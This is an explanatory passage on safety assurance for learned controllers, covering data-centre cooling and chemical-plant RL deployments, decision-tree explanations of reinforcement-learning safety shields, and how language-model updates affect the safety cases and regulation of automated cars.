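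Some industrial plants have moved beyond trials and use learned models in routine service. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a system from DeepMind and Google that had taken direct control of cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the best action that satisfies a list of safety constraints. The plant's own control system checks the instruction again before carrying it out, and operators can switch back to conventional control at any time. The system saved about 30% of the energy on average. It combines a learned model with two layers of hand-written checks, but it plans with predictions and does not learn a policy by trial and error.

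Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, reported that its reinforcement learning algorithm controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days in 2022. The plant's owner formally adopted the algorithm the following year. Both examples involve slow processes with a conventional controller or trained operators ready to take over, unlike a car travelling at 20 m/s. All the power grid results described in earlier sections come from simulation.

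### Can people read the check?

If a safety case relies on a shield, someone must be able to tell whether the shield is right. The braking rule fits on one line, but a shield computed from a model is often a table with thousands of entries. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2025) converts such tables into decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about the situation.

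One large tree would be hard to read, so the explanation has three levels. The top tree sorts every state into one of four categories: safe (every action is allowed), critical (only some are), dangerous (every action is too risky, but nothing bad has happened yet) and unsafe. A second tree covers one group of critical or dangerous states and gives the permitted actions. At the third level, if someone asks why an action is forbidden, the software traces the most likely ways that action could end badly, even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterward.

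In one example, a car is 4 m from an object and an operator asks why it may not keep its speed. The top tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. The second tree shows that only braking is allowed below 5 m. The trace shows that if the car keeps its speed for one more step, it will be 2 m from the object and will hit it within another two steps even if it brakes.

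The table gives the number of entries in the shield and the number of nodes in the trees, with averages for the second level.

| Task | Shield | One tree | Top level | Second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
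| Aircraft taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction in size comes from using a tree at all. The levels help mainly in the two tasks with variable speed, where a single tree has over a hundred nodes. The top tree classifies every state in the model exactly as the shield does. However, Rieder and colleagues measure how easy a tree is to understand by its size, and leave a user study for later. Fifty-seven nodes may still be a lot for an operator in a hurry. The trees also depend on people to supply useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hole in a frozen-lake task.

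A readable tree makes the shield's model easier to understand, but it doesn't show whether that model matches the road. The shield for the dry road would still yield a readable tree with the wrong braking distance in it. Even so, an engineer is far more likely to notice a wrong number in a tree than in a table of 232,216 entries. For instance, the motorway shield enforces a fixed gap of 20 m at speeds of up to 29 m/s. With the values used above and a car in front that can brake at 8 m/s², RSS would require 52 m at 29 m/s. The fixed gap may be adequate in a simulator where no car brakes that hard, but a reviewer who can read the rule could ask whether it is.

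### When the language model changes

Language models change every few months during the years a car stays on the road. How a new version affects an approved safety case depends on which parts of the argument rely on the model.

If engineers used a model to write a rule or a reward before approval, a new version of that model does not change the approved system. The safety case needs reopening only if engineers use the new version to write a new rule or retrain the policy.

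If a car relies on a model's judgement while driving, each new version of the model needs new safety evidence. Suppose the maker showed that the old version gave no dangerous answer in 3,000 sampled scenes, which supports a failure rate below about 0.1%. Those answers are not evidence about the new version, so the maker has to repeat the sampling, along with any road tests in which the model's answers affected the driving. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) deals with reusable safety arguments for cars driven by models that combine vision, language and action. Such a pattern can save the maker from writing the argument again, but the maker still has to gather the evidence for the new version.

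If a language model proposes manoeuvres and a complete formal check decides which ones the car carries out, the claim that the car never takes a forbidden action still holds when a new version replaces the model. The claim that the car reaches its destination may not, because the check might keep rejecting the new version's proposals. If the check does not always enforce every constraint, as when *LA-RL*'s planner finds no plan that satisfies them all, safety also depended partly on the old model's proposals, so the maker has to test safety again with the new version.

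Regulators have not settled how to handle model updates. EASA lists them among the changes that AI systems may be sensitive to. The Dutch authority reassesses how each software update affects the exemptions it has granted. But the Netherlands has also proposed an "AI management system" at the UN, under which authorities would audit how a company develops, tests and changes its models. The stated advantage is that model updates would not need new approval.

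An audit of the process seems adequate for a model that only drafts rules for people to check. It is much weaker for a model that makes live judgements, because it can establish that the company tested a new version, but the safety case depends on what the tests found. Until regulations are clearer, a carmaker that uses live judgement would have to fix the exact model version in its contract and keep that version running for as long as the cars are on the road, even after the supplier has moved to a newer one.
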